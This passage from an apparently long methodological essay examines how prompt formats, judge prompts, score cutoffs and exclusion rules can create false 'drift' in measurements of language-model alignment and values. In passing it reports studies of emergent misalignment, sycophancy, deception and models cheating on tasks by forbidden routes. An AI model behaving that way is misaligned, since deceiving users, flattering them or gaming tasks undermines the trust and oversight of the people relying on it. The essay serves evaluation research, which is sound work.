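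Comparing the effect with differences between countries makes it sound larger than it may be. Country averages differ much less than individuals do, because averaging hides disagreement within each country. But drift studies also compare averages, and a shift of more than 0.114 between two waves would be striking on a scale of this kind.

The researchers also tested models' choices, in case the problem was asking about values directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The models then evaluated the letters. The researchers varied four things: whether a model compared two letters or rated each alone, whether the scale had four, five or six points, which role the model played, and whether it had to give its reasoning first. Across the six dimensions, this gave 24 comparisons,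 and 13 had a p-value below .01, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average.

The number of points on a scale should not affect which cultural tone a model favours, and its effects were small, at most 0.09 by the researchers' measure. The role had effects of up to 0.37. Khan and colleagues chose the roles on the assumption that their views should not differ, but a hiring manager and a job applicant could have different views of a good cover letter. Even with a good reason for the difference, if the role in the prompt changed between waves of a drift study, the measured values would change while the agent stayed the same.

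Khan and colleagues' clearest case concerns a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Mazeika and colleagues had made the model choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or in another. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs, presenting each pair in both orders. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral midpoint, the model chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score.

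Khan and colleagues attribute most of the inequality to the forced choice. But a model with a slight lean could choose the neutral option every time, which would hide the lean from the data. A simple preference for the first option can't explain the unequal scores either, since showing each pair in both orders would cancel it. The four-point scale may have measured a weak tendency that the five-point scale was too coarse to register. Whichever scale is better, a team that switched scales between waves would see a hierarchy of nations appear or vanish even if the model stayed the same.

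There is less evidence that values are stable, and it concerns a different kind of variation. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) gave six models a standard 24-question survey of cultural values. Each model answered as 54 different people, who varied in nationality, age and gender, and was asked every question ten times per person. This produced 12,960 replies for each combination of model, language and option order. Within one language, the answers for different people were highly correlated, and the researchers concluded that each model expressed fairly consistent values.

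High correlations do not rule out drift. A correlation measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together, so it stays at 1 if every answer in one set moves up by the same amount. The result may also mean that the models were poor at playing different people, since their imagined nations differed much less than real ones do.

When Zhong and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, the answers shifted. They scored the size of this shift against the differences among people from nine nations, with a score above 1 meaning that the shift was larger. Scores ranged from 0.23 for LLaMA-2-13B to 1.03 for Qwen-14B. Asking the same questions in Chinese and in English also produced notably different values. The study therefore supports stability across imagined respondents, but not across option orders or languages. Khan and colleagues allow that stable preferences may exist in narrow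 cases and cite four studies that argue for such preferences.

### Tests of alignment

Fewer of these experiments measure the behaviors that drift studies usually track, such as honesty or acceptance of oversight. Dickson (2025) studied models fine-tuned on insecure code, which can lead to misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Misalignment doubled when the prompt requested structured output (a fixed, machine-readable layout).

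The rise in Kaplan's opening example was also roughly a doubling. A team could produce a similar rise by asking for structured replies in the second wave so that its software could read them more easily. It would be wrong to attribute that rise to the passage of time, but the extra misaligned answers are real, and an agent that behaves worse when it writes for a program is a problem for anyone who uses it that way.

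A five-day project in July 2026 tested alignment evaluations more broadly, spending about $80 on the final run. The team gave 14 models 26 variations of each prompt, ranging from typos and layout changes to changes in tone and framing. Three evaluations measured honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team predicted that more capable models would be less affected and that deeper changes to a prompt would have larger effects than superficial ones.

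Neither prediction held up. The effects differed by model, evaluation and variation, with no clear trend, and many scores were so close to 0 or 1 that they could barely move any further in that direction. On the sycophancy evaluation, nearly all the models' behavior changed more when the team changed the prompt than when they repeated it. The other two evaluations showed the same pattern less clearly. One variation, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently made the models more sycophantic. The effect was weaker in more capable models, but that relationship depended largely on a few less capable Llama models.

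The study was too small to settle much more than this. The team used only seven original prompts, two each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, and collected four answers per variation. For a yes-or-no measure with a true rate of 50%, four answers give a standard error of 25 percentage points. Pooling two prompts lowers it to about 18. A 10-point effect, which would matter in a drift study, could easily be missed, and a few answers could create the appearance of one. Failing to find a relationship with capability is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Two or three prompts also provide little evidence about whether the results would hold for other questions on honesty or sycophancy.

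### Does the sensitivity belong to the model or to the scoring?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from how researchers extracted answers, either by taking the most probable letter or by searching the reply for exact wording. If a change of format leads the model to write "Option 2" or "fifty years" where the scoring expects "B" or "50 years", a correct answer can be marked wrong, and the model appears to have become less accurate even though its answer means the same thing.

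They scored replies both by such rules and with a judge that knew the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 templates fell from 28 points with the rules to 0.5 with the judge. It also fell for the older LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8, which suggests that some early results from that generation of models depended heavily on the scoring method.

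The judge also made rankings more consistent. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the correlations between the rankings, so that 1 would mean the same order every time. The fair comparison uses the same four open models for both methods:

| Questions | Letter probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

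On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking remained unstable even when the judge scored the answers. Adding the three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, but a group that includes some clearly stronger models is easier to rank. In mathematics, where the scoring rules could recognise equivalent expressions, the rules and the judge each gave a correlation of about 0.96. This supports the argument that rigid scoring was at fault, because well-designed rules worked as well as a judge.

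A careless judge could make results look stable, so three students also marked 600 answers for each of six sets of questions. Across all the sets, the judge's verdicts agreed closely with the students' majority, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker on questions about stories, at 0.67, but the students agreed no better with one another on those questions.

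When students marked the answers, only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. Over all six sets, the figure was 73%. Rigid matching cannot explain why the other results changed, since people did the marking. An average can stay stable while many individual results change, if about as many answers become right as become wrong. These changes cancel out dependably over hundreds of questions, but much less so over three.

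An earlier comparison, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), supports a similar division. It instructed four small open models to reply with a single letter, then checked whether the most probable letter at the start of the reply matched the answer the model went on to write. The two differed 10% of the time for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-7B. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU was 30% when scored by the most probable letter and 51% when scored by the written answer. The written answers were also steadier for every model except Mistral, for which the two methods were about equal.

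Reordering the options still changed the written answers. Wang and colleagues measured consistency by entropy, which is 0 when a model gives the same answer every time and 1 when it divides its answers evenly between two options. Under reordering, Gemma's entropy was 0.87 based on letter probabilities and 0.56 based on written answers. Reordering had a larger effect than typing errors or swapped words in all four models. The comparison is somewhat biased toward that result, because for the other changes the researchers first took a majority vote over five option orders, which smooths out variation. But an entropy of 0.56 without rigid matching is still a good deal of inconsistency. Hua and colleagues kept the options in the same order in all their templates, so their findings do not cover this effect.

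In August 2026, *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) directly challenged the findings of Hua and colleagues by reporting large effects even with a judge. Thakur, An and colleagues reworded the problems, whereas Hua and colleagues had mostly changed the instructions and layout around them. One language model produced the rewordings, for instance in the passive voice, in the manner of a chef or as a computer program. A second model discarded any that changed the correct answer, and a third judged the replies. Eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters answered 1,500 problems in school mathematics, harder mathematics and general knowledge, with about 20 rewordings of each.

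The main result is a gap of 74.7 percentage points between best-case and worst-case accuracy. Best-case accuracy counts a problem as correct if the model solves any version of it, and worst-case accuracy only if the model solves every version. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems as originally worded, 99.2% in the best case and 38.2% in the worst.

This is a demanding standard, since every additional rewording gives the model another chance to fail. If each rewording independently caused an error on 5% of the problems a model had solved, its average accuracy on those problems would be 95%, but it would solve only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of them in all 20 versions. The result would change at least once on the other 64%. Like the 27% of questions on which Hua and colleagues found some change, this figure counts every problem with any change, so it is a poor guide to how far an average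 would move.

Thakur and colleagues also report how often each type of rewording made a correct answer wrong. The rate was 11.7% for extra white space, 41.2% for recasting the problem as a program, and 48.9% for breaking it into a series of smaller questions. Recasting the problem as a program also corrected 21.6% of wrong answers. For a model that solved 60% of the original problems, close to the study's average, those two rates imply that accuracy would fall 16 points, to about 44%, on the program versions. Few teams would make such a drastic change between waves by accident. The white space figure is more worrying because that kind of change can go unnoticed.

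They also find that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak ones can gain more than they lose. Much of this pattern is arithmetic, since a model that already solves 95% of the problems can gain at most 5 percentage points but can lose up to 95.

It is harder to tell how much of the effect comes from the models under test. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write, check and judge, the share of problems on which a correct answer was lost fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. Nearly all of that drop occurred when they changed the checker and judge. The ranking of the models by fragility hardly changed, so the study is better evidence of which models are more sensitive than of how sensitive they are.

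No human checked the rewordings or the verdicts, and the researchers call this the most important open question about their exact numbers. Some of their examples are odd. One rewording, as they quote it, asks how thick several books are without giving any measurements, and Phi-4 replies that the information is insufficient. If the full version also leaves out the measurements, the reply is correct and the checker should have discarded the problem. Another example spells out the sum needed to count some apples and oranges, yet Qwen3-8B is still marked wrong. That model scored only 48% on school mathematics, against 88% for the older Qwen2.5-7B, although it did better on general knowledge. Lost or misread replies might explain such a result better than an inability to add.

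The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Rigid scoring produced many of the largest swings in average accuracy, and using a judge given the right answer removes most of them. The students' marks confirm that individual answers still change with the wording. How much they change under heavy rewording is uncertain until people check the rewordings.

Studies of values can only partly use the remedy that Hua and colleagues propose. Their judge could compare each reply with a correct answer, which is a fairly easy task. There is no correct answer to whether an agent should question a shutdown order, so the judge must interpret the reply, and its verdict can depend on the reply's style and on the judge prompt.

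### Which effects could pass for drift

Whether a format effect looks like drift depends on how small a change the study can detect. If an agent gives misaligned answers 10% of the time and each wave has 1,000 independent answers, a difference of about 2.6 percentage points between waves is significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 answers per wave, a difference of about 0.8 points is significant.

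If values respond to rewording as accuracy did in the tests with a judge, rewording the instructions would rarely move the result past the first threshold. A standard deviation of 1 point across templates implies a typical difference of about 1.1 points between two templates. That is too small to notice with 1,000 answers, but it would look significant with 10,000. Punctuation changes are less predictable. Most have little effect and a few move the result by 5 points or more, although this evidence comes from 2023 models and rigid scoring.

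Reversing the options, removing a neutral answer or changing the direction of a scale can shift the results of a value survey at least as much as the changes that drift studies report. Asking for structured output can also create apparent drift when misalignment is rare, because a doubling of a low rate is alarming even if the increase is only half a percentage point. Gaps that depend on choosing the best or worst version of every question after seeing the results could not be mistaken for drift, because no team would use such a set of questions in a survey wave.

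Keeping the format fixed removes these differences only if the agent responds to that format the same way in both waves. Sclar and colleagues found that performance across formats was only weakly correlated between models, so a format that suits one model may not suit another. Updating an agent could likewise change how it responds to a particular format. A team that used that format throughout would then measure a change that another, equally reasonable format might not show.

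## Experiments that grade the same answers again

A new prompt format can change what an agent writes, so a difference in scores between two formats may come from the agent or from the scoring. If a team instead grades the same stored answers with two judges, two judge prompts or two cutoffs, the agent's behavior is fixed, so every difference comes from the scoring.

The comparison is also more precise than one between fresh samples, because both judges grade the same answers. Suppose one judge flags 60 of 1,000 stored answers as misaligned and another flags 80, and they agree on 55 of these. Switching to the harsher judge adds 25 flags and removes 5, so the measured rate rises by 2 percentage points. Only the 30 disputed answers contribute to the standard error, which is

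√( 25 + 5 − (25 − 5)²/1,000 ) / 1,000 ≈ 0.54 percentage points.

The rise is 3.7 standard errors. If each judge had graded its own new sample of 1,000 answers, the standard error would have been 1.14 points, and the same rise could have been due to chance.

Researchers often report how well two judges agree, usually as Cohen's kappa. The judges in the example give the same verdict on 97% of answers, which sounds impressive until one notices that most answers are acceptable. Two judges who flagged 6% and 8% of answers at random would already agree on 87%. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

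κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.97 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.77.

If the 30 disagreements had split 15 each way, kappa would still have been 0.77, but the two rates would have been identical. Kappa therefore describes how often individual verdicts match, while the difference between the rates depends on whether more disagreements go one way than the other.

### Rewording the judge prompt

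Xinran Zhang used this design in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* This is the study in which DeepSeek V3's harmful rate depended heavily on the judge prompt. Zhang collected one answer from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the answers under 12 judge prompts. This produced 28,812 verdicts, of which 4.6% were unreadable.

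Every judge prompt defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior. Half had the judge break the answer into claims and check each one, and half had it give one overall judgment. Half gave the judge the role of an experienced safety evaluator, and half described only the task. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, changing only the wording.

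| Model whose answers were graded | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Swing across 12 prompts (points) | Largest swing from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
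| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The swings are calculated from unrounded rates. GPT-4.1's rate barely changed, but a low rate under one prompt doesn't guarantee a small swing. Kimi K2.5's rate was only slightly higher than GPT-4.1's under one prompt, at 3.9%, but reached 17.7% under another.

Zhang concluded that wording mattered more than the two deliberate changes. Asking for an overall judgment raised the average harmful rate from 10.7% to 13.6%, and leaving out the expert role raised it from 11.4% to 12.9%. The largest swing from rewording averaged 10.8 points across the six models. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because it compares the largest swings from rewording with differences between averages. For DeepSeek, the average harmful rate ranged from 20.6% to 29.9% across the four combinations of the deliberate changes. A 20-point swing between prompts meant to be equivalent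 is still large.

The third version of the wording was nearly always the harshest. Zhang noted that it described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while another version used "senior AI safety evaluator", and suggested that such phrases lead to different levels of strictness. The job title can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's rates were also highest with the third version in the two combinations without an expert role.

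As with prompt formats, the range of the 12 results overstates the change a team would expect from switching its judge prompt once. For DeepSeek, the results from any two of the 12 prompts differed by about 10 points on average, which would still be more than three standard errors with 400 answers per wave.

Most of the variation came from HarmBench's 100 requests concerning copyrighted material, whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts. Averaged over all six models and all requests, the rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a swing of 11.9 points. Copyright requests are a quarter of the test, so they account for roughly 10 of those points. The swing was 5.4 points for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological threats and 3.5 for cybercrime. It was zero for harassment, but only because the judge found no harmful answers in that category under any prompt.

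Zhang attributed the copyright result to answers whose harmfulness is open to interpretation, such as a paraphrase of a protected text. This matters for studies of values, where many answers are also open to interpretation. For example, if an agent asks a question before shutting down, judging whether it has accepted human control is more like judging the copyright cases than a request for malware. Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows that the prompts produced different grades, but not which grades were right.

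### Running the same judge twice

Some disagreement between gradings remains even when a team changes nothing. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured this disagreement on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt. GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini answered 500 prompts about coding and mathematics, and a fixed version of GPT-4.1 judged the answers at temperature zero.

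The judge saw each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and each time chose one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke coded the verdicts from −2 to 2 and averaged the two for each pair. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative average as a loss, and zero as a tie. Yorke also converted the averages over all prompts into a score from 0 to 100.

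Hosted models are not fully repeatable, even at temperature zero. Three identical runs gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but an average of 21.2% of prompts had a different outcome from one run to the next. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

This gives a baseline for assessing other changes. Yorke varied the judge's instructions in three ways and, in an earlier experiment, replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges. The last column below shows the share of outcomes that would have changed on a rerun without the alteration.

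| Change to the scoring | Change in score (points) | Outcomes that changed | Expected from reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put factual accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 20.2% |
| Describe the task as coding help | +0.5 | 23.3% | 19.5% |
| Ask for the verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 13.4% |
| Use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | about 0.2 | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| Use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge | −4.0 | 35.0% | 19.3% |

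Putting accuracy first and switching to Gemini each barely changed the score. Gemini and GPT-4.1 disagreed on more than a third of the prompts, but a team that looked only at the average would conclude that they were interchangeable. The two new judges used different software and settings, so some of their disagreement may not come from the models themselves.

Asking for a verdict without reasoning had the largest effect on both measures. This prompt also dropped an instruction to write a reference answer and look for errors, so Yorke treated it as a change to several instructions at once. Most of the outcomes that changed became ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of all outcomes. Yet this setup was one of the most repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. A judge can give the same verdict every time and still disagree systematically with another reasonable setup, so repeatability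 alone isn't a good enough reason to choose a judge.

The unstable verdicts were concentrated among close calls. When the judge had rated a pair as exactly tied in one run, the outcome changed between two other runs 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when its average preference had been one of the two strongest. Across all 17 runs of GPT-4.1, which used eight sets of instructions, only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome.

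Arena-Hard measures which answer is better, not what a model values, and its judge compares answers instead of grading each one separately. Random grading changes should still cancel out in a drift study's average, since this requires only that they go in both directions. A list of the particular questions on which an agent "changed its mind" is much less reliable than the average, because many of those grades would have changed if the judge had graded the same answers again.

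### Replacing the judge

Zhang's data do not clearly show that changing the judge model matters more than rewording its instructions, although it ought to. In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 judge prompts equally among Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax M2 and GLM-5, and GLM-5 received all four prompts with the third, harshest wording. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of answers as harmful, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Sonnet.

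Zhang described GLM-5 as producing systematically higher rates. The first experiment suggests that its prompts were responsible, because Sonnet also flagged more answers under GLM-5's four prompts (about 17.0%) than under the four given to MiniMax M2 (about 11.6%). When each was compared with Sonnet on the same prompts, MiniMax M2 and GLM-5, which had appeared to be the harshest judge, were both about 3 points more lenient than Sonnet.

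Individual verdicts matched less well with three judges than with one. The average kappa between two setups was 0.62 when Sonnet used all 12 prompts and 0.47 when three judges split them. The largest swing for any model rose only slightly, from 24.2 to 25.0 points, and the average swing fell from 13.4 to 11.4. Because the judges used different prompts, the experiment can't cleanly separate disagreement due to the judge from disagreement due to the prompt.

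Yorke found a similar level of agreement between judges, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses on the five-step scale. Kappa was 0.44 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, 0.48 between Claude and Gemini, and 0.55 between GPT-4.1 and Claude. It was 0.76 between two runs of GPT-4.1, so the sensible benchmark for two different judges is 0.76 rather than 1.

Part of this disagreement comes from known biases. A judge with a position bias favours an answer because it comes first or second, which is why Arena-Hard reverses every pair. The reversal cancels a constant preference but can produce half-point scores. When the judge slightly preferred one answer at first and then rated the reversed pair as equal, the average was half a point, which Yorke counted as a win or a loss. Counting half-points as ties lowered the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun from 21.2% to 19.3%,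 so combining the two orders explains only a little of the instability.

Soumik's tests showed that one judge can favor longer answers while another favors shorter ones. Arena-Hard's official scoring adjusts for style and gives more weight to strong preferences. Under that scoring, GPT-4.1 mini got 48.0% in one of Yorke's earlier runs, where 50% would mean equality with o3-mini. Its unadjusted scores in the three later runs with the same judge instructions were all above 50%. The scoring rule therefore seems able to determine which model comes out ahead, although the runs took place months apart and the model served under the judge's name may have changed in between.

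A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, guarded against this by using one judge from OpenAI and one from Meta. They calculated the change in each behaviour separately for each judge and then averaged the two changes, so they did not have to assume that a score of 40 from one judge was equivalent to a 40 from the other. Yorke's results hint at family preference, but ambiguously. GPT-4.1 mini lost 4 points when Claude replaced its close relative GPT-4.1 as judge, but replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini made almost no difference. The opposing model, o3-mini, is also from OpenAI, which makes the comparison a poor test of family preference.

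A judge's preference for its own model family could matter in a drift study if an update makes the agent write more like the judge, for instance because the developer trained the agent on text from the judge's family. A constant preference is less of a concern, for the reasons Kaplan gives.

### Moving the cutoff

Much research on misalignment uses scoring rules from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025). That paper first reported emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that training on insecure code or another narrow task can cause. A judge rated each answer for alignment with human values, from 0 for totally misaligned to 100 for totally aligned, and separately for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30. The study excluded answers that scored below 50 for coherence, since garbled text is weak evidence of a model's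 values.

Domingues and colleagues say that most later studies kept these rules. They cite *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which found that misalignment rates changed substantially when the same answers were scored with different judges or cutoffs.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether one of their conclusions depended on using a score of 30 as the cutoff for misalignment. Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar outputs to related inputs. They applied it to models that they had deliberately made misaligned, partly by training them on risky financial advice, and compared misalignment before and after, with GPT-4o as the judge. They then took 509,453 scored answers from 20 models before consistency training and from 75 training runs, and recalculated the results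 at five cutoffs without running the judge again.

| An answer is misaligned if it scores below | Runs in which misalignment fell | Average change in the misalignment rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | −1.6 |
| 25 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 30 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 35 | 96.0% | −6.7 |
| 40 | 96.0% | −6.7 |

The direction was the same in at least 96% of runs at every cutoff, but the average fall was 1.6 points at a cutoff of 20 and 6.7 points at 40. Two teams with the same half a million answers could therefore report either figure without making a mistake. Africa and Mani elsewhere used a change of 5 points as a threshold for calling a method non-neutral. The average change in these runs would be below that threshold at a cutoff of 30 but above it at 35.

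The results in the table are identical at cutoffs of 25 and 30, and again at 35 and 40. This would happen if the judge gave nearly all its scores in multiples of ten. Raising the cutoff from 25 to 30 would then change nothing, because no answers would score between 25 and 29, while many would score exactly 30. If so, the five cutoffs amount to three, and a team could move the average effect from 4.3 to 6.7 points by writing "30 or below" instead of "below 30", a difference that few readers of a methods section would notice.

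Domingues and colleagues used a scoring method that softens this cliff. Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible one. They took the average of the valid scores, weighted by these probabilities:

s = Σ t·p(t) / Σ p(t),

where t is a score and p(t) its probability. If a judge puts 60% on a score of 20 and 40% on a score of 40, the result is 28, and the answer counts as misaligned every time. Drawing a single score from the same judge would give 20 or 40, so the verdict would depend on luck. The weighted score makes grading more repeatable and spreads scores along the scale, though an answer at 28 is still a close call.

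Africa and Mani read the growing effect as a sign that consistency training mostly removes borderline answers, those scoring between 20 and 40, and leaves severe misalignment in place. The table alone doesn't establish this, because a higher cutoff counts more answers as misaligned to begin with. Even if training removed the same fraction of answers at every level of severity, the drop in percentage points would be larger at higher cutoffs. Telling the two explanations apart requires the starting rate at each cutoff.

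The check of direction also covered easier cases than the main analysis of this kind of misalignment. Misalignment fell in 97.3% of the 75 runs checked at the usual cutoff, but in only 71.9% of the 160 runs in the main analysis. Several training methods in the main analysis had average effects close to zero, and a small shift in scoring is most likely to reverse the sign of a small effect. The 75 runs also shared 20 starting models, so they provide less independent evidence than the extremely small p-values suggest. The check seems to establish that a clear fall remains a fall at any of these cutoffs, but not that a doubtful one would.

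### Deciding which answers count

Rules for which answers count in a rate's denominator, such as the coherence filter, can create drift as easily as a cutoff can. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 narrow data sets and tested them for eight kinds of misaligned behavior, including deception and sycophancy. The share of coherent answers fell by an average of 23 percentage points for Ministral-3-14B and 26.5 points for Qwen3-8B, so the filter left a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set of answers to grade.

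Suppose an agent gives 1,000 coherent answers, 100 of them misaligned. An update then garbles 230 of the acceptable answers and changes nothing else. The filter removes the garbled answers, and the misalignment rate rises from 10% to 100 out of 770, or 13%. If the update had garbled misaligned answers instead, the filter would have made the agent look safer. Reporting the share of answers removed alongside the misalignment rate at least makes such a change visible.

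Refusals pose a similar problem. Africa and Mani counted them as aligned and gave them the top score. Domingues and colleagues kept refusals in the total when a prompt asked for something dangerous, because declining was the right response. They left refusals out when the judge had to compare the answer with a known fact, as in tests of deception, because a refusal contains no answer to compare.

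Both rules are sensible, but they can give different results for drift. For example, an agent might give 1,000 answers in one wave, of which 200 are refusals and 80 are misaligned, and then 400 refusals and 60 misaligned answers out of 1,000 in the next. If refusals count toward the total, the misalignment rate falls from 8% to 6%. If they are excluded, it stays at 10%. Comparing the two rates shows that the agent refuses more often but misbehaves just as often when it does answer. In Africa and Mani's re-scored data, refusals were only 1.2% of answers, so the choice would hardly have mattered.

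How graders score cheating can have a much larger effect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The largest figure is at least 23 times the smallest. Time horizon measures capability, but the same scoring question arises in studies of values when an agent reaches the requested result by a forbidden route. A team that changed its rule on cheating between waves could report a large change even if the agent had stayed the same.

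Even with the same answers, judges, cutoffs and exclusions, the size of a change depends on how a team expresses it. Domingues and colleagues divided each rise in misbehavior by the largest rise that was possible:

Δ = (r₂ − r₁) / (1 − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates before and after training. This lets them compare behaviors with very different starting points. Deception was already common before training, with rates of 46% to 70% depending on the model. Gemma-4-31B's average score of 0.425 for deception therefore corresponds to an increase of somewhere between 13 and 23 percentage points. A reader who took 0.425 to mean 42.5 points would overestimate the change by a factor of two or three.

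### Why rankings survive when levels do not

The same experiments also showed considerable stability. In Zhang's study, the six models ranked in much the same order from safest to least safe under every judge prompt. Zhang measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.96. Six models form 15 pairs, so the rankings from two judge prompts differed on fewer than one pair on average.

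Domingues and colleagues scored answers with two judges and fixed cutoffs and did not find drift in every model, as they should have if flexible scoring produced it wherever researchers looked. The misalignment rate of Qwen3.8-27B went from 13.5% to 13.7% after training on the harmful data, perhaps because the training method reached only part of that model's unusual architecture. Models trained on the same prompts with harmless answers also showed almost no shift. The large changes in other models are therefore unlikely to be artefacts of the judges alone, although loss of ability may explain part of the change in Ministral-3-14B, which also became noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

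Rankings are robust because many scoring changes affect all models in the same direction. Let V be a model's true misalignment rate and g(V) the rate measured under a particular specification. If g rises whenever V rises, the worse of two models always gets the higher measured rate, whether the specification is lenient or harsh, so the models' ranking is correct even if every measured rate is wrong. For the same reason, the measured direction of a change in one agent is correct, provided that both waves use the same specification.

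The measured size of a change can depend on the grading prompt even when its direction does not. DeepSeek V3 had a higher harmful rate than GPT-4.1 under all 12 of Zhang's prompts, but the gap ranged from 10.1 to 32.3 points. If GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 had been earlier and later versions of one agent, the agent would have appeared to get worse under every prompt, but the estimated decline would have varied by a factor of about three.

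If the specification changes between waves, even the direction of a measured difference may be wrong. The team then compares g₁(V₁) with g₂(V₂), which can differ even when V₁ and V₂ are equal. Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than DeepSeek under every one of the 12 prompts. But Sonnet's rate was 21.9% under the harshest prompt, while DeepSeek's was 13.3% under the most lenient, so a team that graded each model with a different prompt could have concluded that DeepSeek was safer.

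The order of the models can also change under a fixed specification if the judge's errors vary from one model to another. This matters most when the models' scores are close. Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests and checked whether any two prompts produced different orders for a pair of models. This happened in 83.6% of the samples for GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6, and in 67.9% for Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet. DeepSeek remained the least safe model in at least 99% of the samples. Yorke found the same pattern on a longer list. When Arena-Hard's method placed GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models, three runs of the same grading put it 11th, 7th and 11th, because several of its neighbours had scores within about two points.

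The versions of an agent before and after a routine update will usually be more like two closely ranked models than like the top and bottom of a ranking. Kaplan's opening example is a rise of half a percentage point, far smaller than the gap between DeepSeek and any other model in Zhang's study. So if two specifications largely agree on a ranking that includes very different models, that is weak evidence that they would agree about drift in one of those models.

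Drift studies also need absolute levels, not only rankings, for practical reasons. A developer may decide to withdraw an agent if more than 10% of its answers are harmful. GLM-5's harmful rate was 7.9% under one of Zhang's prompts and 26.6% under another, so the choice of prompt would determine whether the developer withdrew it. The model's rank would not help with that decision. Someone who monitors a single agent has only a series of rates, with no other agents to rank it against.

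A stable misalignment rate can also hide changes in individual behaviors. Domingues and colleagues compared 104 trained models on the eight questions most often used to detect emergent misalignment and on their own set of eight behaviors. The rate from the short test correlated well with the average change, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the short test, the typical largest difference in any one behavior was 0.28 on their scale, four times what resampling the questions would produce. Deception accounted for most of the large differences. An agent could therefore become more deceptive and less abusive between waves with no change in its overall rate.

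## Comparisons over time in which the test or the judge changed

Researchers who vary formats or regrade stored answers deliberately change one part of the measurement and hold the rest constant. A study of a deployed model compares results from two dates, between which the provider may have changed the model, the judge or both. Even an unchanged test can work differently on a new model in ways nobody planned.

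### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered side by side. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1. In the first version of their paper, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and the share of generated programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. These results seemed to confirm what many users already suspected, that GPT-4 had got worse.

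The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that the number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They interpreted this to mean that all four versions were equally bad at the task and only the default guess had changed.

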